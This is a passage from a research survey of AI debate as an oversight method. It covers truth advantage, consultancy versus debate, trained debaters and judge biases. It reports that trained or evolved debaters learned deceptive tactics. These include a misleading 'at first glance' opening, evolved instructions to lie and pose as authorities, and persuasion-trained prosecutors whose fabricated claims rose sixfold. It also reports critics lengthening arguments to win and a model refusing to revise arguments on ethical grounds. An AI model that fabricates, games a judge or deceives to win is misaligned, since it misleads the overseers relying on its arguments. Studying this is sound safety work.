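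However, accuracy could fall even if consultants improved equally on both sides. If a judge accepts a consultant's answer 71 percent of the time when it is right and 29 percent when it is wrong, the judge's accuracy is 71 percent. If the consultant's persuasiveness then rises by 2.5 log-odds on each side, the judge accepts right answers 97 percent of the time and wrong ones 83 percent, and accuracy drops to 57 percent, although the truth advantage hasn't changed. A consultant who always persuaded the judge would leave accuracy at 50 percent. In self-play debate, by contrast, equal improvements on both sides cancel out.

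The falling accuracy therefore shows that relying on a single advocate becomes riskier as the advocate gets more persuasive, but not that selection made the consultants especially good at defending falsehoods.

A small rerun suggests that the right side had little room to improve. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, used the original code with an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo and 40 questions. Consultants persuaded the judge 97.5 percent of the time when right and 67.5 percent when wrong. Those rates imply an average judge accuracy of 65 percent, not the 57.5 percent Fleming reports. Judges of debates were right 82.5 percent of the time, which is higher than the 75.6 percent Khan and colleagues reported for stronger debaters, but the margin of error with 40 questions is about 12 points. The rerun supports debate's lead over consultancy but is too small to test whether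 more persuasive debaters help the judge.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern in later models, with GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B judging claims about Covid and climate. Both were more accurate when a consultant argued for the right verdict and much less accurate when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Their accuracy was more stable in debate, although GPT-4o's judgments depended partly on whether the correct debater spoke first.

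### How people judged the same debaters

In the main human experiment, Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments from 21 people on 47 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions of each argument. The judges were right 88 percent of the time in debates and 78 percent in consultancies. Their accuracy in debates corresponds to a truth advantage of 346 Elo points, compared with 196 for the model judge, though the people also started with a better idea of the answer. Letting the human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

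| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The experimenters read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments and recorded the causes, sometimes more than one per case. In 67 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had used the evidence poorly, usually by choosing weak quotations. In 26 percent, it had failed to respond adequately to its opponent. The most common problem in consultancies, at 74 percent, was that the judge couldn't get a consultant with the wrong answer to reveal the key evidence. Many of the errors in debate therefore happened because the side with the right answer argued poorly. Better debaters might avoid these errors, though the side with the wrong answer would improve too.

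A further experiment, with 519 judgments on 32 questions, tested whether the ratings from model judges held for human judges. It used two debaters rated below GPT-4-Turbo (141): Claude 2.1 with four versions (79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 versions (−60). These ratings combine the results from all three model judges. People judged debates between copies of these weaker models less accurately, as the main finding would predict. But the results for the two models were very similar, even though their ratings were 139 points apart, compared with 62 points between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models probably rank debaters differently because different things persuade them.

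### Quotations, length and concessions

The truth advantage depended heavily on the quotation system. Compared with debates that included both arguments and quotations, judges were less accurate when Khan and colleagues left only the debaters' arguments and much more accurate when they left only the quotations. The debaters' own prose thus helped the wrong side, at least with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The researchers kept the arguments because human judges would find a debate of only quotations unnatural. They warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge could not tell.

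Longer arguments also earned higher ratings in a separate tournament, where the researchers told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. This effect had complicated their early work on critique-and-refinement, which tended to lengthen arguments. They could not tell whether its higher win rate came from better arguments or more words. Both sides can write longer arguments, so length probably distorts the measure of persuasive skill more than the measure of truth advantage. The strict word limits were meant to prevent both distortions.

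Concessions were harder to control. Critique-and-refinement made them more common, because a critic could ask a debater defending a wrong answer for evidence that the story didn't contain. To discourage concessions, the experimenters repeated the assigned answer in the request for a rewrite and told the debater that it could ignore unhelpful feedback. They also told the critic to suggest ways of arguing without quotations when the story offered no support. Claude 2.1 still occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument, so the experimenters used the original in those cases.

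These concessions could inflate the truth advantage of 196 points. If the debater with the wrong answer conceded in 3 percent of debates and lost them all, it would have won 25.2 percent of the rest, and the truth advantage in those would be only slightly lower, at about 189 points. If it conceded in 20 percent, the advantage would be 143 points, about a quarter lower than measured.

### Why the judge could not read the story

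Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY partly because its long stories contain passages that can be used to support a wrong answer. They advise against datasets such as MMLU, where debaters assigned wrong answers tended to concede or point out the errors in their own solutions. Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. They suggest using models not trained to be honest or harmless, which might argue for falsehoods more readily.

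Debate also didn't help when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In earlier tests, GPT-4 served as both debater and judge on 10 collections of questions, including MMLU. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than the best method that used a single model. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Replacing the judge with a weaker model, Claude 2, brought no improvement. On very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively. Hiding the story from the judge avoided these problems by forcing it to rely on the debaters. The main results therefore apply to judges who have less information than the debaters, but not necessarily to judges who are less capable.

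That distinction may explain why a later experiment found a different effect of judge strength. In the tournament study, debate's lead over consultancy was larger with stronger model judges. Elasky and colleagues replaced a judge from the Qwen3.5 family with a larger one and found that the lead shrank. The larger judge raised the consultancy score by 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1 but changed the debate score by no more than 0.005. Their results fit the hypothesis that debate helps most when the critic is much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A stronger judge can narrow that gap if it can work out the answer itself, but the judges in the 2024 tournament couldn't read the story, and being more capable would not have let them work out what was in it.

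## Debaters trained or selected to win

A model trained to win debates receives a reward that depends only on the judge's verdict. If the experimenter assigns sides at random, the model defends the wrong answer in about half of its training debates, and it gains as much from arguing better for a wrong answer as for a right one. Training should therefore raise both its correct rating (its rating when defending right answers) and its incorrect rating (its rating when defending wrong ones). Judges become more accurate only if the correct rating rises more than the incorrect rating.

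The table starts with a debater who has a correct rating of 100 and an incorrect rating of −100. It shows the effect of adding 150 points to one or both ratings, first in self-play and then in matches between the new version and the old one.

| Ratings that rise by 150 | Judge accuracy in self-play | New version wins when right | New version wins when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76% | 76% | 24% |
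| Both | 76% | 88% | 43% |
| Correct only | 88% | 88% | 24% |
| Incorrect only | 57% | 76% | 43% |

A debater can become much more persuasive without changing the judge's accuracy if it improves equally on the correct and incorrect sides. If accuracy rises, the debater's rating gained more on the correct side, but its rating on the incorrect side may have gone up or down. To find out which, the experimenter has to match the new version against the old and count its wins on each side separately.

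It isn't obvious in advance whether training or selecting debaters to win will help the correct side or the wrong side more. In the 2024 tournament study, more skilled debaters had a larger advantage when arguing for the truth, but selection helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer.

### Reinforcement learning at Anthropic

Radhakrishnan tried this kind of training on Claude 2 for the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Neither of the two arguments about a question could reply to the other, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents. A judge model then gave each answer a score called a logit. If the logits were $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, the rewards for the two arguments were

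$$r_A = \ell_A - \ell_B \qquad\qquad r_B = \ell_B - \ell_A$$

With two possible answers, the difference between the logits is the judge's log-odds for A. The reward is therefore in the same unit as skill and truth advantage, and computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

The debaters' Elo ratings rose during training, and best-of-N sampling raised them further. Radhakrishnan plotted the ratings for correct and incorrect assignments separately, but the written results cover only the overall rise.

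Judge accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent, but those figures compare successive versions of the judge, which was learning from the answer key at the same time. Accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' ratings. This roughly matches the second row of the table, where a model gets better at defending right and wrong answers alike, although a slightly greater improvement in defending right answers could have gone undetected.

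In initial experiments, before the judge was trained too, the debater also learned to open its arguments for wrong answers by granting that the right one might look correct "at first glance." The judge favored this opening, which required no evidence from the story and could only help the wrong side. The problem went away once the judge trained on correct answers, perhaps because the phrase then marked the argument as false.

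### Training on the judge's confidence

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. They began by training a small model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. About a fifth of the speeches came from the human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues, and GPT-4-Turbo produced the rest by choosing among 32 versions of each argument.

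Arnesen and colleagues also needed a better judge, because an unmodified GPT-4-Turbo sided with consultants 72 percent of the time, even though half of the consultants were defending wrong answers. They fine-tuned it on verdicts from human judges, which made it more accurate and brought its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

Two copies of the debater then argued over each question in two turns. One copy wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, so each debate branched into four transcripts. The judge scored each transcript by its confidence in that copy's answer. A closing speech received the score of its own transcript, and an opening speech received the average score of the two transcripts that followed from it.

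The last step used a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. If the judge's confidence was $c_1$ after one speech and $c_2$ after the other, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(c_1 - c_2)}}$$

For confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, this is about 80 percent. Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer, so the model learned which way of defending an answer worked better, not which answer was right. Each of 1,252 questions supplied three pairs from each side, or 7,512 in all. The researchers repeated the process once with new debates from the improved model.

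Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with those trained only to imitate speeches. An increase from 75 to 79 percent, for example, would raise the truth advantage by 39 Elo points. The debaters' rating when arguing for the correct answer would have gained 39 points more than their rating when arguing for the incorrect one.

Arnesen and colleagues don't report separate win rates for the two sides, and readers can't work them out from the overall figures. The trained model beat its starting version 82.5 percent of the time, but each win covers a pair of debates with the sides swapped. A model won the pair if the judge's confidence in it averaged more than 50 percent across the two debates. A model that earned 80 percent confidence on the right side and 25 percent on the wrong side would average 52.5 percent and win the pair, despite losing the wrong-side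 debate. Even a small, consistent edge could win many pairs.

### What the consultants reveal

More can be worked out about the models that Arnesen and colleagues trained as consultants. A consultant has no opponent, so its overall win rate can change. If $w$ is that win rate and $a$ is the judge's accuracy, with equal numbers of right and wrong assignments, then

$$\text{wins when right} = w + a - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{wins when wrong} = w - a + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

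Training raised the consultants' win rate from 36 to 50 percent, while accuracy stayed near its average of 68 percent with no detectable trend. Their win rate therefore rose from about 54 to 68 percent when they argued for the right answer, and from about 18 to 32 percent when they argued for the wrong one. Because they became more persuasive by the same amount on both sides, judges got no better at finding the truth.

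Fully trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. Consultants quoted 70 percent fewer, though that drop was barely significant, and 98 percent of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. The debaters' methods also carried over to another judge. Win rates before the trained judge and before an unmodified GPT-4o correlated at 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The debaters' heavier use of quotations may explain why debate training, unlike consultancy training, favored the correct side.

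Judges' accuracy rose with the debaters' skill both on questions where the model already leaned toward the right answer and on questions where it didn't. When the researchers let the starting version pick an answer to defend, it picked correctly on 66 percent of questions. Judges were right on 82.5 percent of those questions and 65.7 percent of the others, which correspond to truth advantages of 269 and 113 Elo points.

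### Did it help to answer the opponent?

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether refutation helps the judge by giving the judge arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, side by side | 75% |
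| Debate | 77% |

Hearing both cases and comparing them accounted for 7 of the 9 points that separate debate from a single consultant. Refutation can account for at most the other 2, and those may instead come from a difference in training, because the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had trained alone.

A one-turn version separates these explanations. Neither debater can answer the other, so a debate looks like two consultancies side by side, and only the training differs. Judges were as accurate as in two-turn debates. In the second half of training, they were also more accurate with every version of the debaters than with any version of the consultants, although the difference for the final consultants was not significant. Having an opponent seems to have taught the models to argue more informatively, but letting them reply did not measurably change judges'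 accuracy.

The debaters' replies were often poor. In one debate about why a family in a story was traveling together, the possible answers were to colonize planets or to make money. Each debater called the other's case a "misinterpretation" of a character's words, which gave the judge little help in choosing between them. Refutation might have mattered with a model that wrote better rebuttals.

Better models haven't yet changed the result. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, without training them, and found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference. The critic's first statement already responded to the other side's answer, and that single objection did help.

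The truth advantage in these experiments thus comes mostly from the better evidence for the right answer, and it provides little support for the original assumption that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

### Strategies evolved to persuade

In an experiment published in October 2025, Reedi and colleagues improved debaters by changing their instructions and leaving the models unchanged. They started with 35 instructions in seven families, such as logical argument, appeals to authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they discarded the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model replaced it with new variants of the instructions that did best in tournaments. In one family, used as a control, they kept the worst instructions instead.

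One version of this process selected strategies by persuasion rating, and the other by truth Elo, which credits both sides when the judge is right. The debaters, the judge and the writer of new instructions were all copies of the same Qwen2.5 model, with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters.

In the persuasion contests, each strategy defended both the right and the wrong answer, once speaking first and once speaking second on each side. The strategy with the higher sum of the judge's log-probabilities over the four debates won the match. Reedi and colleagues therefore had the data to rate strategies separately on the right and wrong sides, but they published only the pooled ratings.

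The main result concerns the *generalization gap*, which is accuracy on the questions used to select strategies minus accuracy on new questions. A positive gap means the strategies worked less well on new questions. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for the smallest and largest question sets.

| Model size | 3 questions, persuasion | 3 questions, truth | 100 questions, persuasion | 100 questions, truth |
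|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −2.3 | 11.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 32B | 1.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72B | −7.1 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

Persuasion had the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and question set. The largest difference, 13.9 points, comes from the smallest model with only three questions. With 100 questions, persuasion's gap was smaller by 0.6 points for the 7B model and 3.2 for the 72B model, while truth's was smaller by 1.6 for the 32B model.

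Some of this difference comes from how the strategies were chosen. A strategy selected for accuracy on three questions may have done well on them by chance, which won't carry over to new ones. Selecting for persuasion doesn't inflate accuracy on the original questions in this way. A small gap between old and new questions doesn't mean high accuracy, since a strategy can do equally badly on both. Reedi and colleagues report that strategies selected for persuasion often matched or exceeded those selected for truth on new questions, which is stronger evidence that selecting for wins didn't harm the judge's accuracy.

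For the 7B model with 10 questions, persuasion ratings correlated at 0.89 with accuracy on new questions, so more persuasive strategies also had a larger truth advantage, as in the 2024 tournament. But the correlation covers all seven families, including the deliberately inept one, and such a wide range makes a strong correlation easier to get. The wrong answers may also have been easy to beat, because the researchers used whichever wrong option came after the correct one in the dataset. The earlier QuALITY experiments had used the most tempting wrong option.

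In a run with the 7B model and 100 questions, strategies based on logic led most of the way, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. At a different stage of the project, one series of deceptive instructions began with short orders such as "You lie" and developed into long advice to pose as the leading authority and claim a broad consensus. A debater can make those claims for any answer, so they probably raise both its correct and incorrect ratings.

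### Training against one side in 2026

More recent work has moved away from assigning both sides at random. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on math problems with a weaker AI model as judge. One copy chose an answer, and a second copy, the critic, was rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. The critic's side was therefore fixed, whether or not the answer was correct.

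The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Such a critic is highly persuasive, but its wins are almost no help in judging the answer. Limits of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced.

Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic only for convincing the judge of the truth, using an answer key, but the critic improved slowly. The same model readily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when that was its only task, so the difficulty seems to have been persuading the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N selection instead of training and found that strengthening the critic as well as the solver did not measurably improve accuracy.

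When a model has no opponent, rewarding it for persuasion can sharply increase both its persuasiveness and its fabrications. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court. The prosecutor always argued for conviction and was rewarded mainly for increasing a juror model's belief in the defendant's guilt. When jurors started at 10 percent, a four-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that belief by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

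After training in Wei and colleagues' study, the juror's belief in guilt averaged 96 percent. The study doesn't compare strong cases with weak ones, but such a high average leaves little room for a difference. Even if a quarter of the defendants had been innocent, the average for that quarter could not have been below 84 percent. Misrepresentation, false evidence and logical argument were all among the tactics most strongly associated with higher belief, and the reward did not distinguish among them.

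## What the judge already believes

In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, some jurors started out 10 percent sure of guilt, so any increase had to come from the prosecutor's arguments. Win rates don't account for the judge's initial belief, so a truth advantage calculated from them includes any lean the judge already had toward the right answer.

For two copies of the same model, the problem looks like this in log-odds:

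$$\text{log-odds of a correct verdict} = b + d$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds that the judge picks the right answer before hearing any argument, and $d$ is what the debate adds to it. The measured truth advantage is $b + d$. If a judge would be right 76 percent of the time without the debate and learns nothing from it, the measured truth advantage is still 200 Elo points.

### Asking the judge first

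The remedy is to record each judge's answer before and after the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this with 507 people and eight language models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. Each pair had one true statement and one false one, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated it for three rounds.

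Each statement fit a wider belief. Someone who thinks no aircraft has flown reliably faster than sound will probably reject the true statement, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They will find the false statement, that the government paid for exploratory research and then lost interest, more likely. In the first round of the debate on this question, one copy of Claude pointed out that Concorde began passenger service in 1976. The other, which had not yet seen that argument, wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." That line is most likely to appeal to a judge who already doubts that such aircraft existed.

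Carro and colleagues asked people about their broader belief and kept the groups with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal in size. An earlier study of Covid and climate claims had similarly compared mainstream and skeptical judges. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. The models usually had the facts already, so the researchers assigned them a belief in some runs but not in others.

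The table shows accuracy before and after the debate for people and for three of the models without an assigned belief. The last two columns convert those figures to Elo points.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Apparent truth advantage | Added by the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | 53 | +114 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | 390 | +90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | 230 | −75 |
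| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | −17 | −184 |

Going by the final verdicts alone, the side arguing for the truth had a much larger advantage when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge than when people were. But people became more accurate after reading the debates, while Claude became less accurate, though its decline could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

### Corrections and harmful reversals

Of the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, 38 were right before it and 53 were right after it. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong.

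Fewer than half of this group started with the right answer, so accuracy had more room to rise than to fall. If the 23 people who changed their answers had done so at random, there would have been about 13.5 corrections and 9.5 harmful reversals, because 54 started out wrong and 38 started out right. The actual split was much more lopsided, with 35 percent of those who started out wrong switching to the right answer and only 11 percent of those who started out right switching to the wrong one.

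Thirteen of the 19 corrections came from people whose wider belief was wrong. This group's accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading a debate that included arguments for the true one.

Another 80 people each questioned a single consultant, also Claude Opus 4.5. The consultants produced 16 corrections and 18 harmful reversals. They changed more judges' minds than the debates did (43 percent against 25 percent), but about equally in both directions. Even so, the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. Counting only corrections would have made the two methods look about equal, at 20 percent of judges for consultancy and 21 percent for debate. Debate's net gain of 16 points and consultancy's net loss of 2.5 are 19 points apart, with a margin of error of about 17, so debate's lead is probably real but could be small.

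Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related questions. After a debate about the flight ban, for example, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The 89 people in this condition were right 58 percent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the result was not distinguishable from guessing.

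Taking a vote among judges helped more than letting them talk. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, majority votes were right 43 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. In a separate experiment, people who discussed the debate after reading it became more confident but no more accurate.

Cognitive biases can distort a judge's verdict, as prior beliefs can. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetoric aimed at common biases shifts people's verdicts toward the side that uses it.

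### A lower bar for every answer

A single advocate can also make a judge more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues measured this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), using 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. The judges received the image, the question and a proposed answer, either with or without a short explanation supporting that answer.

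| | Answer alone | With a plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judges accept right answers | 77% | 87% |
| Judges accept wrong answers | 58% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 58% | 57% |

With the explanations, judges did better on right answers but worse on wrong ones by nearly as much, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The explanations would therefore seem to have little effect if we looked only at accuracy, or to help if we looked only at right answers.

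Cai and colleagues separated the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. They converted the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers to a common scale. The average of the two measures how willing the judge is to accept answers in general, and the difference measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. These correspond to persuasive skill and truth advantage, which are calculated the same way but with log-odds instead of the bell curve. The explanations made 12 of the 14 judges more willing to accept answers, but had no clear effect on the judges' average ability to tell right from wrong.

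The effect depended on the explanation's content. Generic text unrelated to the question made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better on average than a plain explanation.

### Why people gained and most models did not

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Human judges knew little about the topics, and the model judges in the 2024 tournament couldn't read the story, so both had something to learn. The five larger models in the 2026 study had probably been trained on the facts. They answered 85 to 93 percent of the questions correctly before the debate, and only GPT-5.2 made a statistically significant gain.

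To see whether debate could correct a model that started out wrong, the researchers told the models to hold a wider belief that was either right or wrong. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after the debate.

| Judge | Told the right belief | Told the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
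| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

GPT-5.2's average accuracy rose by only one point, from 51.5 to 52.5 percent, because it gained 13 points when the prompt supplied the right belief and lost 11 when it supplied the wrong one. For GPT-5.2, and less clearly for Claude, reading both sides strengthened whichever belief the prompt had supplied. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to correct, but it still remained wrong 80 percent of the time.

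A model told to hold a belief is a poor substitute for a judge who already holds it. The prompt asked the models to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the wrong answer may have been following the first instruction, so these results are weaker evidence about persuasion than the results for people.

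The smallest models were instead swayed by the order of the arguments. Without an assigned belief, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83 percent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42 percent when it came second. Its average of 63 percent was lower than the 74 percent it scored before reading any arguments. Showing each debate in both orders kept this bias from favoring either answer, but it couldn't restore the judge's accuracy.

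Carro and colleagues tentatively propose that the gap in ability between judge and debater matters too. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters to learn from them, and the small models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. But GPT-5.2, a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4, gained from the same debates, so closeness in ability can't be the whole explanation.

Weak judges can benefit from debate on other kinds of questions. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in their math experiment by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Training then worked better with a critic than without one, and better still if the first debater could reply to the critic. With that extra reply, the trained model was nearly as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and no reply. This is possibly because a weak judge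 can check a single step in a calculation once a debater points to it, whereas a judge who has never heard of Concorde can't check whether it flew.

The judge's instructions can also change how useful debate appears. Elasky and colleagues found that their original prompt made the judge so suspicious of proposed answers that consultancy scored lower, which inflated debate's lead. With a simpler prompt and a 35-billion-parameter judge, debate still led, by 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1.

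### The persuasion override rate

Some experiments measure how often a falsehood wins but not what the judge believed beforehand. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) used questions from TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. One agent explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, and another argued forcefully for a false one. Neither could reply to the other. The same model wrote both arguments and judged them.

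The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence, so that a confident mistake counts for more than a hesitant one. If $c_i$ is the judge's confidence on question $i$, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate is

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over questions where the false answer wins}}{\text{sum of } c_i \text{ over all questions}}$$

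The experimenters calculated confidence by multiplying two numbers. The first was the judge's own rating from 1 to 5, divided by 5. The second was the probability the model gave to its preferred answer when the experimenters compared the two answers directly. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

Suppose a judge picks the false answer on 30 of 100 questions. If its confidence averages 0.8 when it is wrong and 0.6 when it is right, the weighted rate is 24 / (24 + 42), or 36 percent. If those averages are swapped, the weighted rate is 24 percent. The weighted rate exceeds the plain one only when the judge is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

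Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using word limits from 30 to 300. Most of the models had their lowest weighted rates at limits of 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, the rate rose again for Mistral 7B, rose more gradually for Llama 3.2 and Granite 3.2 8B, and stayed comparatively low for Phi-4 14B. Phi-4 also tended to report high confidence when it was wrong. As the arguments got longer, Qwen 14B and Llama still reached wrong verdicts but reported less confidence in them.

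The researchers suggest that very short answers leave out details the judge needs, while long ones give the false side more room for rhetoric. That would explain the dip, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

An "override" in this experiment may involve no persuasion. One question is whether sharks can get cancer. They can, but a judge that already believed the myth that they can't would choose the false answer without hearing an argument, and that would still count as an override. A judge that was wrong on the same 30 questions before and after the debate would have the same plain override rate as one that started with every answer right and switched to the wrong answer on 30.

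The correct side was also always neutral and the false side always forceful, so the rate can't show whether a false answer won because of its content or its delivery. Giving the forceful instructions to the correct side on half the questions would separate these effects. Since each model wrote both arguments and judged them, a high rate could come from strong arguments for the false answer, weak ones for the correct answer, or poor judgment.

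### Judges that cannot weigh arguments

If a judge can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, all debaters will look about equally skilled. Suttle and Lillis (2026) encountered this problem in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, where four models wrote arguments for both parties in 15 legal appeals and 20 model judges (some of them the same model at different reasoning settings) decided who should win. The original judges had disagreed in each case, so the experiment had no answer key and could measure persuasive skill but not the advantage of arguing for the truth.

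Suttle and Lillis measured how far the advocates' win rates against one another were from 50 percent. A judge whose decisions don't depend on the quality of the arguments should give every advocate a win rate near 50 percent. The small model GPT-5-nano, at its minimal reasoning setting, was the least persuadable of the 20 judges by this measure. The researchers found out why with two further tests. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they had the judge decide a case without arguments, then gave it only an argument for the opposite decision.

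| Judge | Average departure from 50% | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 9 points | 58% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 11 points | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 19 points | 16% | 76% |

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1 look similar in the first column, but for opposite reasons. GPT-5.1's verdicts mostly followed its own view of the case. GPT-5-nano accepted most arguments presented alone, and when it had to compare two, its verdicts were about as stable as coin tosses. DeepSeek-chat was also easy to persuade, but it responded more consistently to differences between the advocates.

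When the judge guesses, the measured gap in skill and the measured truth advantage both shrink. In the earlier example, debater A wins 80 percent of its debates with B when it is right and 40 percent when it is wrong. If the judge decides half of the debates by tossing a coin, those rates become 65 and 45 percent. A's lead in skill falls from 85 Elo points to 36, and the truth advantage falls from 156 to 71, although both debaters argue as before. Repeating the judgment with the arguments in reverse order is an easy way to detect such a judge, because one that can weigh the arguments should usually reach the same verdict both times.

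## Debaters told to argue against their own beliefs

A debater's beliefs can distort a measured truth advantage, just as a judge's can, because a debater assigned the right answer usually also believes it. (For a model, "belief" here means the answer it gives consistently when nobody has told it which side to take.)

A debater may believe the wrong answer. For example, if the question is whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia, some debaters may think it is Sydney, when it is Canberra.

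| | Told to defend Canberra | Told to defend Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Debater believes Canberra | Sincere and right | Insincere and wrong |
| Debater believes Sydney | Insincere but right | Sincere but wrong |

With an answer key, we can check whether a debater is defending the correct answer (the columns of this table) but not what it believes (the rows). Carro and colleagues, in a 2025 study that preceded their work on judges, argue that the rows matter because the original case for debate is about lying. They count a debater as lying when it defends something it believes is false, even if it is true. The debater that believes Sydney is Australia's capital is therefore lying when it argues for Canberra and honest when it argues for Sydney.

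*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, also distinguishes what a model believes from what is true. The experimenters pressure a model to lie, then ask it about the same proposition three times without the pressure. They count its original statement as honest if it matches the belief it gives in those later answers. They score the accuracy of that belief separately.

Self-play offers a rough way to estimate the two advantages. Let $t$ be the advantage of defending the true answer and $\beta$ the advantage of defending the answer the model believes. When the model knows the right answer, the copy defending it has both advantages. When the model is mistaken, its belief helps the other copy:

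$$\text{true side's lead when the model is right} = t + \beta$$

$$\text{true side's lead when the model is mistaken} = t - \beta$$

In the debate-training study by Arnesen and colleagues, the side arguing for the true answer led by 269 Elo points on questions where the model had picked the right answer and by 113 on the others. If the first lead is the advantage from truth plus the advantage from belief, and the second is truth minus belief, then truth adds 191 points and belief adds 78. But this assumes that the evidence for the true answer was equally strong in both sets of questions, and the model probably got the second set wrong because the evidence was harder to find. If that reduced the true side's lead in the second set by 100 points, belief would add only 28, and if it reduced the lead by 156, belief would add nothing.

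### Finding out what the models believe

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with no answer key. Most of the 300 they collected were moral choices, and some were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. In one of the moral choices, a scientist realizes that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and has to decide whether to keep working on it.

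The researchers put the questions to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They told each model to take a clear stance in no more than 50 words and not to give a neutral answer. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model was inconsistent, which left 145 questions.

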